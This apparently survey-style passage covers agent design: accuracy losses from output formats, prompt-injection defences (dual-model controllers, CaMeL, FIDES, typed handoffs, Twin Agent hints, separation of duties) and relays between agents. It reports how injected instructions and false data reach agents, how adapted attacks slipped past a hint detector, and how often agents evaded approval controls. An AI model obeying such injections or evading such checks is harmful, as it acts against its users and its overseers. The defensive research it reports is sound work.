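If most of the loss comes from reasoning inside the format, it should shrink when the model reasons before it formats. Lee and colleagues tested this with their six open models on the three tasks with right answers. Each model first answered in free text, with no mention of a format, then rewrote its answer in the required format. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the result was at most about 1 point less accurate than free text. Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that converting a finished answer preserved nearly all the accuracy of most models.

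Some two-step scores were higher than the free-text scores, by as much as 8 points on the science questions. The second step was only supposed to reformat the first step's output, but it may also have completed unfinished answers or made answers easier for the scoring program to find. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore be a separate benefit of making a second call.

Letting the models think in a hidden scratchpad before giving a single formatted answer worked nearly as well as the two-step process. When the models thought first, their formatted answers scored within about 4 points of their free-text answers in 17 of 18 combinations. The prompt included the format instruction throughout, so the instruction does little harm when the model can reason before it starts on the template. Neither method fully removed the loss in writing quality. Qwen3-8B's LaTeX essays scored 13.7 points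 below its free-text essays, and the two-step process narrowed the gap to 6.1 points.

Banerjee and colleagues' method, CRANE, does both steps in one response. The prompt asks the model to put formal expressions between two markers, and the software applies the mask only between them, so the model can reason freely elsewhere. On maths problems with letters in place of numbers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 38% right with CRANE, compared with 29% when the mask applied from the first token. It also got 29% with no mask at all, partly because 18% of its expressions were invalid.

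One AI component can reason privately and pass only the completed fields to another. The interface stays just as narrow, because the receiver never sees the reasoning. In a defence against prompt injection, the software has to discard the reasoning or keep it on the quarantined side, since passing it on would give an attacker a free-text channel to the model that can act. A second model call roughly doubles the number of tokens, according to Lee and colleagues, and makes the system slower.

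Private reasoning can't make up for content that the fields exclude. Suppose a bug report has only one field, for the file most likely at fault. A sender that reasons first may name the right file more often, but the field still has no room for the fact that the bug appears only when a user clicks "Save" twice.

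## Typed fields and short hints in defences against prompt injection

The free text of the bug report contains the detail about clicking "Save" twice, but it could also contain an attacker's instructions. Anyone defending an agent against prompt injection has to decide how much information from that text can reach the acting model. Published designs range from passing it no readable text to passing it a short note at every step, and their measured effects range from complete failure at the task to no detectable loss in performance.

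### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the software joins the request to the page's text, and the model may mistake a sentence on the page for part of the request. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) compare this with code injection in ordinary software, which processors prevent by not running anything stored as data. Language models have no equivalent protection, because any token in the input can influence the next action.

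Training makes models more resistant to prompt injection but not immune. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a public test in which attackers made 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models. Every model complied with some of the attempts, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Developers can also ask the user to approve each risky action, but Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, expected users to start clicking "OK" without reading.

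### No readable content

In Willison's design, an ordinary program called the controller passes data between the privileged and quarantined models. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then asks for a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes one, the controller stores it as $VAR2, and the privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model sees only the variable names, so instructions in the email can't reach it.

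Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the output is one of those categories and pass it on. Typed fields extend this exception.

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 tasks that simulate office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES, sorted these tasks into three groups. By their percentages, 26 tasks only require moving data from one tool to another. Another 51 require a model to read or summarize text, but the planner's steps are the same whatever the text contains. In the remaining 20, the next step depends on the content, as when the user wants a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. An ideal planner therefore needs no information from the untrusted text in about four-fifths of the tasks.

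Real planners do much worse than this. Costa and colleagues tested a GPT-4o planner that kept untrusted text in variables and had no quarantined model to read it. It averaged 46.5% across the four settings, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary agent. The travel tasks inflate even that 46.5%. None of them was possible without reading the text, but the planner was counted as completing 43% of them, partly because it guessed which hotel had the best reviews.

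Kim and colleagues' system, Prompt Flow Integrity, adds a quarantined model and warns the user before untrusted data reaches a sensitive action. On a modified AgentDojo, it completed 62% of tasks, compared with 81% for an ordinary agent, and no attack succeeded. The researchers examined 108 failures on tasks that the ordinary agent had completed. In 76% of them, the trusted model had mishandled the hidden data, mostly by using invalid variable names. These errors therefore caused most of the loss, and better models may avoid them.

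The system used 91% more tokens than the ordinary agent on AgentDojo and took 63% longer. Its perfect security score depends on users heeding its warnings, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as blocked whenever it triggered one. Users would see about 1.5 warnings per task, compared with 4.1 if the system asked about every tool call.

### A plan fixed in advance

Hiding a value from the privileged model doesn't make the value trustworthy. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, the quarantined model might extract the wrong address from a doctored file, and the privileged model would pass it on without seeing it. According to Willison, Google DeepMind's CaMeL addresses this flaw in the dual-model pattern. It turns the user's request into a program and checks at each step that data goes only where it should.

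The privileged model writes this program before the system reads any untrusted data. A restricted interpreter then runs it, tracks where each value came from, and calls the quarantined model when it needs to turn text into structured values. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the privileged model never sees those values, but the program can branch on them. Untrusted text can therefore affect which sequence of actions runs, but every possible sequence is written in advance. A program with three yes/no branches has at most eight.

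The planner has to foresee every situation that matters. To operate a computer, for example, it must write checks and fallback strategies for screens it will never see. Bug fixing is hard to plan in advance because the agent usually chooses its next step based on the result of its last test.

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. To save computation, they let CaMeL retry a failed program 3 times instead of 10. They put the original paper's figure at about 35%, so the lower retry limit probably explains only a small part of the gap. The rest may come from programming errors and refusals by the security policy as well as lost information. CaMeL is also slow, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because a single task may involve writing a program, rewriting it after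 errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

### Typed answers and security rules

FIDES chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. Its software labels data as trusted or untrusted and hides the untrusted parts in variables. When the next step depends on hidden text, the planner can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to a given type.

When the task is to add a meeting only if an email proposes one, the planner first asks whether the emails contain a meeting request and reads the yes/no answer. If the answer is "yes", it asks for the date, time and participants. These go into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. Only 1 bit from the emails has influenced the planner's choice of action, even though the calendar entry may contain a lot of text.

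*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, applies the same idea to bug reports. A quarantined model answers a question about a report with one of three fixed words, so each call gives the report at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence. According to the paper, this limit holds only if the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more, and the acting agent loses the protection if it opens the report itself.

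FIDES also has security rules that block many consequential actions once untrusted text enters the planner's context. Costa and colleagues measured the planner with and without these rules. The table gives simple averages over AgentDojo's four settings, with no attacks.

| Agent | Tasks completed with GPT-4o (%) | Tasks completed with o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 84.3 | 84.0 |
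| Ordinary agent with rules | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, no rules | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| FIDES with rules | 50.0 | 60.8 |

FIDES loses performance both by making the model work through variables and by imposing rules. Working through variables lowered GPT-4o's score by 24 points, but it lowered the score of o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, by only 6. Adding the rules then lowered GPT-4o's score by another 11 points and o1's by another 17. The stronger model handled the interface much better, but it couldn't complete tasks that the rules prohibited.

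If untrusted text may never determine the next step, an agent can complete at most about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks. Many banking tasks, for instance, involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the rules are meant to stop. FIDES with o1 nearly reached these limits, completing 56% of the banking tasks and 54% of the Slack tasks.

Typed answers could make some of these tasks possible, but Costa and colleagues didn't enforce answer types in the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. The results therefore measure how much hiding data and applying rules reduces capability, and provide little evidence about typed fields.

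The rules stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues judged to be a real injection. Without the rules, attacks on FIDES with GPT-4o still succeeded about one-seventh as often as attacks on the ordinary agent, because the planner could open a variable and read the untrusted text.

### Three typed handoffs

Jacob and colleagues tested typed fields in a method they call type-directed privilege separation. The quarantined model's messages, which they call handoffs, can contain only integers, decimal numbers, yes/no values, choices from a fixed list, and short combinations of these.

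| Assistant | Model | Success, undefended (%) | Success, typed handoff (%) | Attack success, undefended (%) | Attack success, typed handoff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0 |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0 |

The shopping result is weak evidence that two scores can replace a review. In that assistant, the acting model receives only the median support score, the median relevance score and the number of reviews. The benchmark, WebShop, has no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some. Success depends on finding a product that meets requirements such as colour and price, and the product description may be enough for that. Testing the assistant without reviews would show whether they affect success.

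The bug-fixing handoff is the most elaborate of the three. A quarantined agent reads the bug report, explores the code and fills in the fields. A planning agent, which never sees the report, uses the fields to write three possible plans. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report and an attempted fix, returns only the number of the best plan. The acting agent then receives the fields and that plan.

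The width of the fields depends on the size of the project. The estimate below assumes 4,000 files of 1,000 lines each.

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of bug | 52 | 5.7 |
| Expected scope of the fix | 3 | 1.6 |
| File, for each code region | 4,000 | 12.0 |
| Role of the region | 8 | 3.0 |
| First and last line of the region | 500,500 | 18.9 |

Each region takes about 34 bits. A handoff with three regions is about 109 bits wide, and one with five is about 177. The judge's choice among three plans adds 1.6 bits. By comparison, a note of 100 letters and spaces is up to 475 bits wide.

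Locations take up nearly all of this width. The handoff can record an "incorrect default value or initialization" in lines 40 to 42 of a file, but not the correct default, the error message, the steps to reproduce the bug or the output the user expected. The acting agent has to infer these from the code, and if the code is consistent with several intentions, the agent may edit the right lines incorrectly.

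The judge can supply a little of the missing content. If the three plans propose different default values, its choice shows the acting agent which value fits the report best. But if all three are wrong, the judge can't correct them. A choice among eight plans would carry 3 bits, but it would require writing five more plans.

The quarantined agent sees the full report and runs on the same model as the ordinary agent, so it may already have a good patch. But a patch is free text, so it can't cross the interface. Jacob and colleagues note that finding suitable fields took considerable testing on a separate set of bugs, and they would like future work to automate this.

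### Hints for the next step

Hu and colleagues allow free text but limit its length. Their system, Twin Agent, has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted material but can't take privileged actions. Those are left to the Safe Agent, which can't read that material. In the bug-fixing version, both agents see the Safe Agent's past commands and their results, and at each step the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters.

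The idea comes from video compression, where an encoder can predict the next frame from earlier ones and send only the difference. The Explore Agent has the Safe Agent's findings so far, so it can leave them out, as a sender can in the theory of side information when it has the receiver's shortlist. It can also leave out details that don't matter yet. For example, once the Safe Agent has opened the right file, a useful hint might be "The default should be None when the user sets no timeout." This hint takes 57 characters and contains only the information that the typed fields couldn't express.

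Let T be the trusted material, U the untrusted material, I the Safe Agent's history and H the hint. Hu and colleagues want a hint that minimizes

D(π(T, H, I), π(T, U, I)), with the length of H at most b,

where π is the agent's way of choosing an action and D measures how far two actions differ. In other words, the Safe Agent should do what an undefended agent would have done in its place. This is a design goal and not something the system computes. In practice, a prompt simply asks the Explore Agent for the missing information.

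Hu and colleagues tested this on 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each repair. With GPT-5.2, the undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and Twin Agent fixed 62.5%. A dual-model version that passed no message fixed none, because its acting agent received no information about the bug. Within the precision of the test, the hints therefore recovered all the performance lost by passing no message. Treating the undefended and Twin Agent scores as independent, the 95% interval for Twin Agent's effect runs from a 7-point loss to a 10-point gain.

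On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and hints of up to 200 characters, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks and the undefended agent 61.9%. The percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Setting | Tasks | Undefended | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 26 (65.0%) | 27 (67.5%) |
| Slack | 21 | 19 (90.5%) | 14 (66.7%) |
| Travel | 20 | 8 (40.0%) | 11 (55.0%) |
| Banking | 16 | 7 (43.8%) | 9 (56.2%) |
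| All | 97 | 60 (61.9%) | 61 (62.9%) |

Twin Agent scored 24 points lower than the undefended agent on Slack tasks, but gains on other tasks cancel this out in the average. There were only 21 Slack tasks, so the fall could be chance. Even if only five tasks changed, all for the worse, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.06. Slack tasks depend on the content of untrusted text more often than office or travel tasks do, which might make them harder to do from hints. But banking tasks also depend on it more often, and Twin Agent did better than the undefended agent on those. A team that wants to use hints for messaging should run a larger test of its own.

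On 60 customer-service and finance tasks from another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 completed 95.0% with or without the defence. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 96.7% without it and 93.3% with it, a difference of two tasks. Both models completed nearly all the tasks even without the defence, so these results are weak evidence about whether hints would hurt performance on harder tasks.

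With hints limited to 50 or 100 characters, Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the undefended bug-fixer, because a second agent follows the whole task.

Hu and colleagues also varied the limit from 50 to 200 characters and tried removing it. Longer hints generally raised both the share of bugs fixed and the success rate of attacks in which the adversary fully controlled the hint. This trade-off is expected, but the results are too imprecise to guide the choice of a length. The share of bugs fixed was measured on 20 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the researchers repeated the attack only 10 times per setting.

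### Comparing the two bug-fixing results

Both defences were tested with GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Lite. In Jacob and colleagues' test on 180 tasks, the agent with a typed handoff fixed 45.0% of bugs and the undefended agent fixed 68.3%. In Hu and colleagues' test on 232 tasks, the agent with short hints fixed 62.5% and the undefended agent fixed 61.2%. Because the task counts and baselines differ, it is fairer to compare each system with its own baseline than with the other system. Typed fields lowered the score by 23.3 percentage points, while hints raised it by 1.3. The choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

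The gap has several possible causes besides the freedom to write in prose. The typed handoff arrives once, at the start, whereas hints arrive throughout the task, so the Explore Agent can respond to what the Safe Agent has just tried. The Safe Agent also works much as an undefended agent would, while Jacob and colleagues' acting agent follows a plan from an agent that never read the report. Experiments that send typed fields at every step, or a single 100-character hint at the start, would help separate these causes.

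Limiting the length of each hint also doesn't stop an attacker from spreading a message over many steps. If the Explore Agent sends 30 hints of 100 characters in one task, their total width is at least 14,000 bits, compared with about 109 bits for a handoff with three regions.

With typed fields, the designers write every phrase that the acting agent can receive from the untrusted side, so an attacker's own sentence can't reach it. Twin Agent uses short hints instead, and relies on the assumption that strong models are hard to hijack with short messages. It also adds a detector that screens each hint and a reminder to the Safe Agent that hints are untrusted.

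Standard attacks on Twin Agent's bug-fixer never succeeded, but attacks adapted to its design succeeded in 4.7% of tasks. Malicious hints got past the detector in about a quarter of tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in about a fifth of those. When Hu and colleagues reran the successful attacks, none succeeded again, so they attribute the original successes to randomness in the model. An attacker who can keep trying could still exploit that randomness. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 62%.

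On DecodingTrust-Agent, even attacks not adapted to Twin Agent succeeded 3.3% of the time with both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, down from 10.0% and 26.7% respectively. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their design offers no formal guarantee. It may suit a sandboxed coding agent whose patches a person reviews, but an agent that can move money needs a stronger assurance.

### False data in a valid format

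Hints and planned programs can carry false information, just as the shopping assistant's scores can. Kim and colleagues call this data injection, and in their tests, resistance to injected instructions didn't imply resistance to false data. An ordinary agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed injected instructions in 12% of AgentDojo tasks, but malicious data misled it in 38%. For GPT-4o the rates were 73% and 45%. Prompt Flow Integrity reduced both to zero by warning the user, who then has to judge whether the data is trustworthy.

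Attack success rates can leave these harms out. Costa and colleagues, for example, don't count an attack that only makes the assistant recommend a particular destination, because it doesn't change which tools the agent calls or leak private data. A team that cares about the quality of recommendations would need to measure the effect of such attacks separately, even if its agent's attack success rate is zero.

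Narrow fields limit the damage a lie can do. A false time slot leads at worst to a wasted hour in the calendar. In Twin Agent, the Safe Agent can check a hint against the code, and Hu and colleagues report that it usually did so and then found the real bug. But some claims can't be checked against the code, such as a report that customers expect prices without tax.

### Restricting what the agent can do

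Designers can also leave the messages unrestricted and limit the actions that follow. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves a theorem about an agent that loses tools when it first reads untrusted content. If the agent permanently loses every tool an injection could call, untrusted text can't make it do anything it wouldn't have done under the user's own plan. The theorem assumes that each injection consists of a single tool call.

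Such a rule can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. The FIDES experiment tested a similar rule on an ordinary agent, which could read everything but lost many actions afterwards. With GPT-4o, its success on Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%. On travel tasks it didn't fall at all, because most of the tools needed there stayed available. Hiding untrusted text in variables raised average success under the rules by 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. A narrow interface can therefore improve performance when the alternative is to take away the agent's tools.

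*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that checks each action just before it runs. The title refers to the accounting principle that the person who proposes a payment shouldn't also approve it. In Jing's system, a planner drafts an action, a fixed set of rules approves or rejects it, a separate program runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. The planner can describe an action with typed fields, such as an operation from a fixed list and a full file path, so the rules don't have to interpret a free-form command. Each approval can be used only once, and only for the exact file that the rules examined.

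Of 117 attempts to evade the controls, 98.3% succeeded with no protection, 30.8% with the full set of checks, and 7.7% once the operating system also confined the agent to a sandbox. Much of the protection therefore came from the sandbox rather than from the division of roles. The final system refused 6 of 54 legitimate actions (11.1%, 95% interval 5% to 22%). Jing traces these refusals to a mismatch between the folders the rules allowed and the smaller area where the sandbox let the agent write. Aligning the two might prevent many of these refusals without narrowing any message.

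Jing also tested three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with only an instruction to seek approval before dangerous actions. By Jing's count, 94.7% of evasion attempts succeeded. That figure treats a model's request for approval as permission to proceed, which makes sense for an agent that can approve its own requests. If a person answers the requests, the rate could be much lower.

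Restrictions on actions also limit the damage from false data, because they apply whatever data the agent receives. If a shopping assistant can spend at most $50 without confirmation, a page of fake reviews can't cost the user more than that on one order.

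## Summaries passed between agents on one task

Agents also pass each other short notes when no attacker is involved. A long task can fill a model's context window (the text it can take in at once), or a developer may want a separate agent for each stage. One agent then gives the next a summary, called a relay, instead of everything it has read and done.

A relay can make the next agent better at its job. Yu and colleagues split simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, such as putting a heated egg in the fridge, between an explorer that finds the object and an executor that handles it. Finding the egg may take many steps of opening cupboards, but afterwards only its location matters. The relay contains little more than "egg 2, found at: countertop 1", so the executor starts without a long log of empty cupboards.

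A relay can also drop something the next agent needs. In one office task from the WorkBench benchmark, a user wanted a to-do item with a deadline of "next Friday". It was Thursday 30 November, and the right date was 8 December. A reading agent running on Qwen3.5-27B wrote the deadline in the relay as 1 December. The relay had no field for the user's original wording, so the writing agent couldn't notice the mistake. When the same model kept everything in one context, it chose the right date.

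### Unlimited relays and a formula for limited ones

Yu and colleagues prove that multiple agents can match any single agent if there is no limit on what they pass to each other. The proof divides the single agent's run into stages and assigns each stage to a new worker with the same model and instructions. Each worker passes on its whole record, so the next one starts where the single agent would have been and continues in the same way. Yu and colleagues conclude that differences between multi-agent and single-agent systems come from compressing what the agents pass on.

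That conclusion goes further than the proof, in which the workers copy the single agent instead of dividing the task. Real workers usually have their own subtasks, instructions and tools, which can change the result even if every worker sees the full record.

For limited relays, Yu and colleagues use the information bottleneck objective. Let M be the first worker's full record, m the relay, X the next worker's subtask and Y what that worker has to get right. A good relay makes this quantity small:

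I(M; m) − β I(m; Y | X).

If the relay is the whole record, the quantity is H(M) − β I(M; Y | X). Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the gain from compressing:

gain = H(M | m) − βΔ, where Δ = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X).

H(M | m) is all the information in the record that the relay leaves out, relevant or not. Δ, the relay information loss, is the part of this that would have helped the next worker. β is the penalty for each bit of that loss, and Yu and colleagues assume that it rises with the next worker's ability. A strong model can find what it needs in a messy record, so a summary helps it little, while a missing fact holds it back. They therefore expect relays to help when a short note can hold everything the next worker needs, and to stop helping strong models when it can't.

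The formula measures improvement in the objective, not accuracy, and counts every omitted bit as a benefit, whether or not it would have distracted the next worker. Suppose a record holds 1,000 bits, of which 4 matter. A blank relay omits all 1,000, including the 4 that matter, so its gain is 1,000 − 4β. That is positive for any β below 250, even if the next worker can't do its job without those 4 bits.

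It also doesn't explain why a complete relay should help strong models less. When the relay is complete, Δ is zero and β drops out, so the same record and relay give every model the same gain. Dividing the whole formula by β would make the predicted gain shrink for stronger models without changing which relay is best.

### Three arms and two baselines

Yu and colleagues compared three setups with the same limit on total steps: an ordinary single agent, a single agent that followed a fixed plan of subtasks and could see its full record, and separate workers that followed the same plan but passed relays. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and a compressed version of Qwen3.5-27B, all much weaker than the best models of December 2026.

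Besides ALFWorld and WorkBench, they used WideSearch (filling tables with facts from the web), WebShop (buying a product that meets a description) and TravelPlanner (writing itineraries). TravelPlanner has separate scores for common sense and for hard constraints such as the budget. The table shows how many percentage points the relays gained or lost against each baseline. Each cell gives the changes for Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, in that order.

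| Benchmark | Against the same plan with the full record | Against an ordinary single agent |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, with worked examples in the prompt | +19.4, +15.7, +2.3 | 0.0, −1.5, −6.0 |
| ALFWorld, without examples | +37.3, +17.9, +0.7 | +17.9, +4.5, −0.7 |
| WideSearch (F1 score for table entries) | +7.9, +6.3, +2.8 | +11.4, +14.1, +2.6 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | +1.1, +18.3, +2.8 | +1.1, +10.0, +4.4 |
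| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | +1.7, +16.1, −23.3 | +1.7, +11.7, −17.8 |
| WebShop | +8.0, +8.6, −0.3 | +5.0, −5.0, +0.3 |
| WorkBench | −0.5, −8.6, −1.4 | −3.3, −6.2, −3.3 |

The middle column broadly fits the argument. Relays helped all three models on the first four rows, where Yu and colleagues judged a short note to be enough, though the strongest model gained little. On WorkBench, where the writing agent needs exact dates and record numbers, relays lowered every score. But several of these differences are tiny. The losses of 0.5 and 1.4 points on WorkBench amount to one and three tasks out of 210, and the 1.7-point gain on TravelPlanner amounts to three trips out of 180.

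The results are also a weak test of the formula, because Yu and colleagues didn't measure β and, as they acknowledge, assigned each benchmark's relay complexity by judging the task's structure. Since neither quantity was measured, the formula can fit gains, losses and reversals. Chu and Shen, by contrast, calculated the information loss from the rules of their tasks and compared it with the measured penalty.

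The largest loss in the study is the 23-point drop on TravelPlanner's hard constraints, or 42 trips out of 180. Yu and colleagues trace one of these failures, in which a user asked for three days in Tucson for at most $1,400 and the workers with relays planned a trip costing $1,599. The program that divided the task had kept the budget out of every worker's instructions. The problem was what the workers could see, and adding that one number to their instructions might have fixed it without longer relays.

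Yu and colleagues also deliberately removed needed facts from the relays. On ALFWorld without examples, leaving out the object's location and state lowered success by 1.5 points for the two weaker models and 5.2 for the strongest. On WebShop, keeping only product names lowered results by 7.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.0 for Qwen3.5-27B. These drops support the theory, but their small size suggests that the workers could often find the facts again. With the stripped relay, GPT-4o-mini still completed 53.7% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 37.3% when it followed the plan with its full record. Most of its gain therefore came from starting afresh rather than from the information in the relay.

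The choice of baseline changes the practical conclusion. Comparing relays with the planned agent that has the full record isolates the effect of the relay, but a developer deciding whether to split the task at all needs a comparison with the ordinary single agent. On ALFWorld without examples, Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.3% as an ordinary agent and 89.5% with relays, a difference of one task. With examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.9% as an ordinary agent, 48.5% when it followed the plan and 67.9% with relays, so the relays only made up for the harm done by the plan.

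The strongest evidence for splitting tasks comes from WideSearch, where the workers beat both baselines with all three models. Its subtasks are mostly independent, so the workers hardly need to communicate.

### One agent or several on the same budget

Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent should normally outperform a multi-agent system when both can use the same number of reasoning tokens. By the data processing inequality, messages made from the full context can't contain more information about the answer than the context itself. They assume that the single agent makes perfect use of its context.

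Their chain of agents did worse than the single agent, as the argument predicts. Another design did almost as well as the single agent. In it, two agents answered the whole question and criticized each other's answers, and a third chose between them. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.7%, this debate 42.0% and the chain 38.6%. With a limit of 100 tokens, the single agent did worst, at 29.0%. That limit leaves almost no room to reason, but messages between agents don't count towards it, so they may have given the multi-agent systems extra room.

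Information dropped from its messages may not explain why the chain did worse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the chain got wrong. The correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning for only 23 of them, so the final agent can't have discarded it in the other 101. An earlier message might have left out a clue, but Tran and Kiela attribute many of these errors to the chain exploring too widely and drifting from the question.

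To see when a chain of agents might beat a single agent, Tran and Kiela damaged the context given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics never put the chain ahead, so distracting text alone isn't always enough to make splitting the task worthwhile.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate how long a task must be before splitting pays. A single agent's record grows at every step, which makes later steps more likely to fail. A fresh agent avoids this but loses something at the handoff. If each agent takes one step, splitting a task of L steps wins when

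L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

Here h is the loss per handoff, s is the length of the relay in tokens, k is the number of tokens each step adds to the record, and λ is how much the loss per step rises with each token of context. Both losses are negative logarithms of success probabilities, so they add up over the task. With Anchan and Sen's illustrative values of h = 0.02, s = 300, k = 400 and λ = 0.000005, the right side is 21.5, so splitting the task is more likely to succeed when it has 22 or more steps. If λ is zero, a single agent is always more likely to succeed.

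They then tested the idea by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, check a ledger of transactions. From separate measurements of the two losses, they predicted that agents taking five steps each would start to outperform a single agent on tasks of 10 steps. Splitting the task did produce higher success rates at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the rates were within 9 percentage points of the predictions. They ran no task shorter than 20 steps, so they didn't test whether a single agent does better below the predicted threshold.

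Long contexts don't harm every ability equally. In a pilot with the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong answers rose only from 5.5% to 6.0%, but the model increasingly failed to include an answer line in the requested form. At the greatest length, it left out that line in 51 of 200 responses, 47 of which still had the right number. Repeating the instruction next to the problem might fix this with fewer resources than splitting the task, though they didn't test it.

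Splitting a task can still make a very large difference. Anchan and Sen cite an audit in which an expert's division of a task with long price tables raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 but GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. They also cite a larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, in which extra agents helped on some kinds of tasks but lowered performance by up to 70% on step-by-step planning. That study's statistical model for predicting when agents help had a cross-validated R² of 0.37, so it left most of the variation unexplained.

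### Summaries of summaries

An agent can't relay a conclusion it hasn't reached. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules are hidden. An agent that knew nothing about a game usually failed, but one that had read a 300-character statement of the rules nearly always succeeded. Relays were also limited to 300 characters, so every game's rules would fit in one.

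In each game, one agent made eight attempts and remembered all of them. In the relay version, eight agents made one attempt each, and each read only the previous agent's note. All six models did worse with relays. On the later attempts, gpt-6-astra averaged 4.57 marks out of 5 with its full memory and 4.12 with relays, which means it lost about a fifth of what it had learned. The weaker gpt-5.6-luna lost nearly half. After eight attempts, the relays did about as well as a single agent did after roughly two and a half to four.

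Liu used two more versions to find where the loss came from. In one, each new agent read the complete record of earlier attempts. In the other, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could consult the complete record. The table breaks down the marks lost on the ten games where each model lost most.

| Model | Total loss | From changing agents | From compressing once | From compressing repeatedly |
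|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. An agent writing a note can't tell which details will matter later, just as a sender can't when it doesn't know the receiver's question. A clue that makes sense only after several attempts looks unimportant at first, so the writer omits it, and it never reaches the agent that could have used it.

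The negative figure for gpt-6-astra means that new agents given the complete record did slightly better than the agent that had made all the attempts. The record contained the screens and actions but not the earlier agent's reasoning, so removing old reasoning may have helped, although the 95% interval runs from almost no benefit to a benefit of one mark.

Choosing the games with the greatest loss probably exaggerates these figures, because a game could make the list through bad luck in the relay runs. But across all 56 games, letting the writer see the record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that gpt-6.1-sol lost.

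Longer notes also helped gpt-6.1-sol, which scored 1.65 on its ten hardest-hit games with ordinary 300-character notes and 3.83 with 1,500-character ones. Asking the writer to keep a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help. With short notes written from the full record, the model scored 3.47, so a designer who needs a narrow interface can keep the full record on the sender's side and write every note from it.

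Liu's two strongest models lost the smallest shares of what they had learned in relays, although Yu and colleagues expected stronger models to lose more from poor relays. Each model lost most on games that it could only just work out. With relays, gpt-6.1-sol lost 0.03 marks on games it had won within two attempts with full memory, and 1.01 marks on games where it had needed at least five attempts or never won. Better models may still have this problem on harder tasks.

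Agents also fail to pass on facts they already have. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, a coordinator wrote free-text instructions to a coding agent. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinator had the name of a required data field but left it out of the instructions. Among builds for compliance review, those with this omission scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44. The omissions might not explain the whole gap, because the difficulty of some builds may have caused both the omissions and the low scores.

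### A better summariser or a better reader

When one model summarizes a document and another answers from the summary, a developer must decide which should be larger. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, and also used GPT-4o to answer from the summaries. The summarizing model saw the question before it wrote.

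On questions about long medical records, replacing a Qwen2.5 summariser of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%. Enlarging the Llama reader from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised it by at most 12%. GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with summaries from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters than with the full records. The larger Qwen summariser needed only 1.3% more computation per summary than the smaller one, because its summaries were less than a quarter as long.

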